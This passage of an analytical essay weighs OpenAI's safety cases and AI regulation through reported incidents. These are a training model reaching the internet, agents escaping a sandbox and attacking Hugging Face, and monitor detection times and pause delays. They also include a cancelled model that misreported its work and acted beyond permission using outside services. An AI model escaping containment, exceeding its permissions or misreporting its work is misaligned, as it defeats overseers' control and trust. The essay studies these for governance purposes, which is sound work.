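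The isolation failed again on 20 September, ten weeks after the July attack, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

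METR's investigation is the clearest example of outside review in this episode, but its effect is unclear. OpenAI announced its August pause eight days before METR published its findings. METR may have shared them with OpenAI earlier, but the company already had strong reasons to act.

### The argument OpenAI now makes

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. The post explains the safeguards rather than setting out a case for a particular model, but it does contain an argument. The main claim is that several layers of protection together are enough at each stage, even if one of them fails. For the research stage, the argument depends on these premises:

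| Premise | Support | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Models in training can't reach the internet | OpenAI gets teams of its strongest models to try to break out | Tests, with two known failures in 2026 |
| Monitors will notice an escape | A replay of the July incident; the alert in September | Tests |
| Staff can stop the model in time | A central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | Developer's word, with some support from September |
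| A model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing | Evaluations of how easy models are to monitor | Tests, and judgement about what they show |
| The layers together are enough | Internal safety review, which a board committee may oversee | Judgement |
| The safeguards work as OpenAI describes | OpenAI's own account | Developer's word |

For the replay, OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from July. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident and partly because of it, so they should be expected to do well on a replay of it. OpenAI used the same method before it redeployed another model inside the company. The new safeguards caught considerably more of that model's earlier misbehaviour, and OpenAI itself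 judged the actions they missed to be of low severity.

The September alert is better evidence because the event was new to the monitors, but it was only one event. At 95 per cent confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only detection rates below 5 per cent.

Under the August rules, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. That would have been soon enough in July, when there were more than 30 hours to spare, but too late for an attack that took ten minutes. Cutting the 35 seconds to one second would hardly help, because most of the delay comes before anyone gives the order.

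The tests of the sandboxes have a similar limit. OpenAI can find out whether today's strongest models can escape, but training is meant to produce a stronger one. The company will need to repeat the tests during training, and each result will apply to a model that is already becoming out of date.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the cancellation was separate from its training pause that month.

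OpenAI, a leading developer, tested a finished model, disliked the results and kept it off the market, so internal evidence can stop a release. On CNBC, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. But users don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the model. The cancellation therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a popular model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe.

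The pauses are better evidence of restraint, because they delayed research and OpenAI says they made it lose ground to competitors. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic said its decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

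### What the law asks for

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives them one way to show that they have done so. Under the code, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a report before releasing a model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe conditions in which that reasoning would no longer hold. The developer must also involve independent evaluators unless, for example, it can't find qualified ones.

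Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Similarly, British courts can punish an offshore operator for ignoring its own safety case. But no California official has to accept the policy first, so a company can make compliance easier by promising less. The law itself requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15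 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centres on published policies and incident reports. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it.

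| Rules | Main requirement | Outside check | Can anyone refuse deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A justified argument for each model | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Not beforehand, but the Commission can act against a model after release |
| California | A published policy, plus fixed reporting steps | No compulsory audit | No |
| New York, from 2027 | A published policy, plus fixed reporting steps | Oversight by a state office | No |
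| White House accord | Internal controls and a board committee | An external auditor | No |

These rules apply less clearly to accidents during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the California and EU requirements, covers released models, and internal models in some cases where they might evade oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an unreleased model. Large developers must give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state has no power to approve a training run.

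A court might be able to stop a developer. Mowshowitz writes that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved its safeguards. Some commentators doubted that the request was compatible with constitutional free speech protections. A judge would also have less technical help than the NRC had when it reviewed Aurora.

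OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before a model crossed one of these limits, its developer would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards. For the first limit, the proof would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce this requirement.

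They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. One that always gives it 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, so lower is better. Perplexity would give regulators a number to check, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. If a prescriptive rule set a perplexity limit, each company would be judging its own compliance with its own private measure.

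Mowshowitz also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body for safety standards by early 2027. Boeing and its suppliers similarly sat on the committee that wrote the aircraft battery standard. Even with such a body, someone other than the developers will have to ask for the tests that developers would rather not run.

### Who could check the arguments?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' claims. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. When a developer allows more access, it can strongly influence the assessment's timing and scope, and what the assessors publish.

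Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, where auditors see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out being deceived by a company about something important only at the fourth. So even a good audit today could miss the kind of false report that Cruise submitted. Several of Brundage's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI or certify products, and would benefit from more demand for audits, but the paper openly describes what auditors can't yet do.

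Just reading the documents may not take many people. If six companies each published three risk reports a year, and ten experts each spent a month on every report, the work would take 180 months, or 15 people working full-time. By comparison, Norway had about 100 people to oversee its offshore installations. Checking the tests themselves, or watching a training run, would take many more people than reading the reports. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, according to the Indian news agency ANI, and those evaluators will have to come from the same small group of experts.

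Making auditors independent may be harder than finding enough of them. Anthropic says its reviewers should not depend entirely on it and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. But only a few companies build frontier models, so a firm that specialises in auditing them will get most of its revenue from those few if they pay for the audits. Brundage and colleagues want people to look urgently for other ways to pay for audits. They also recommend accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Anthropic describes its external review as an experiment, because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

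Auditors would also have to work quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the assumptions behind each audit, and the audit to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. Anthropic gives its reviewers 30 days. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had cancelled its successor by 28 September. A reviewer who started a 30-day review of Astra on 3 September would still have been writing it when OpenAI had finished testing the successor.
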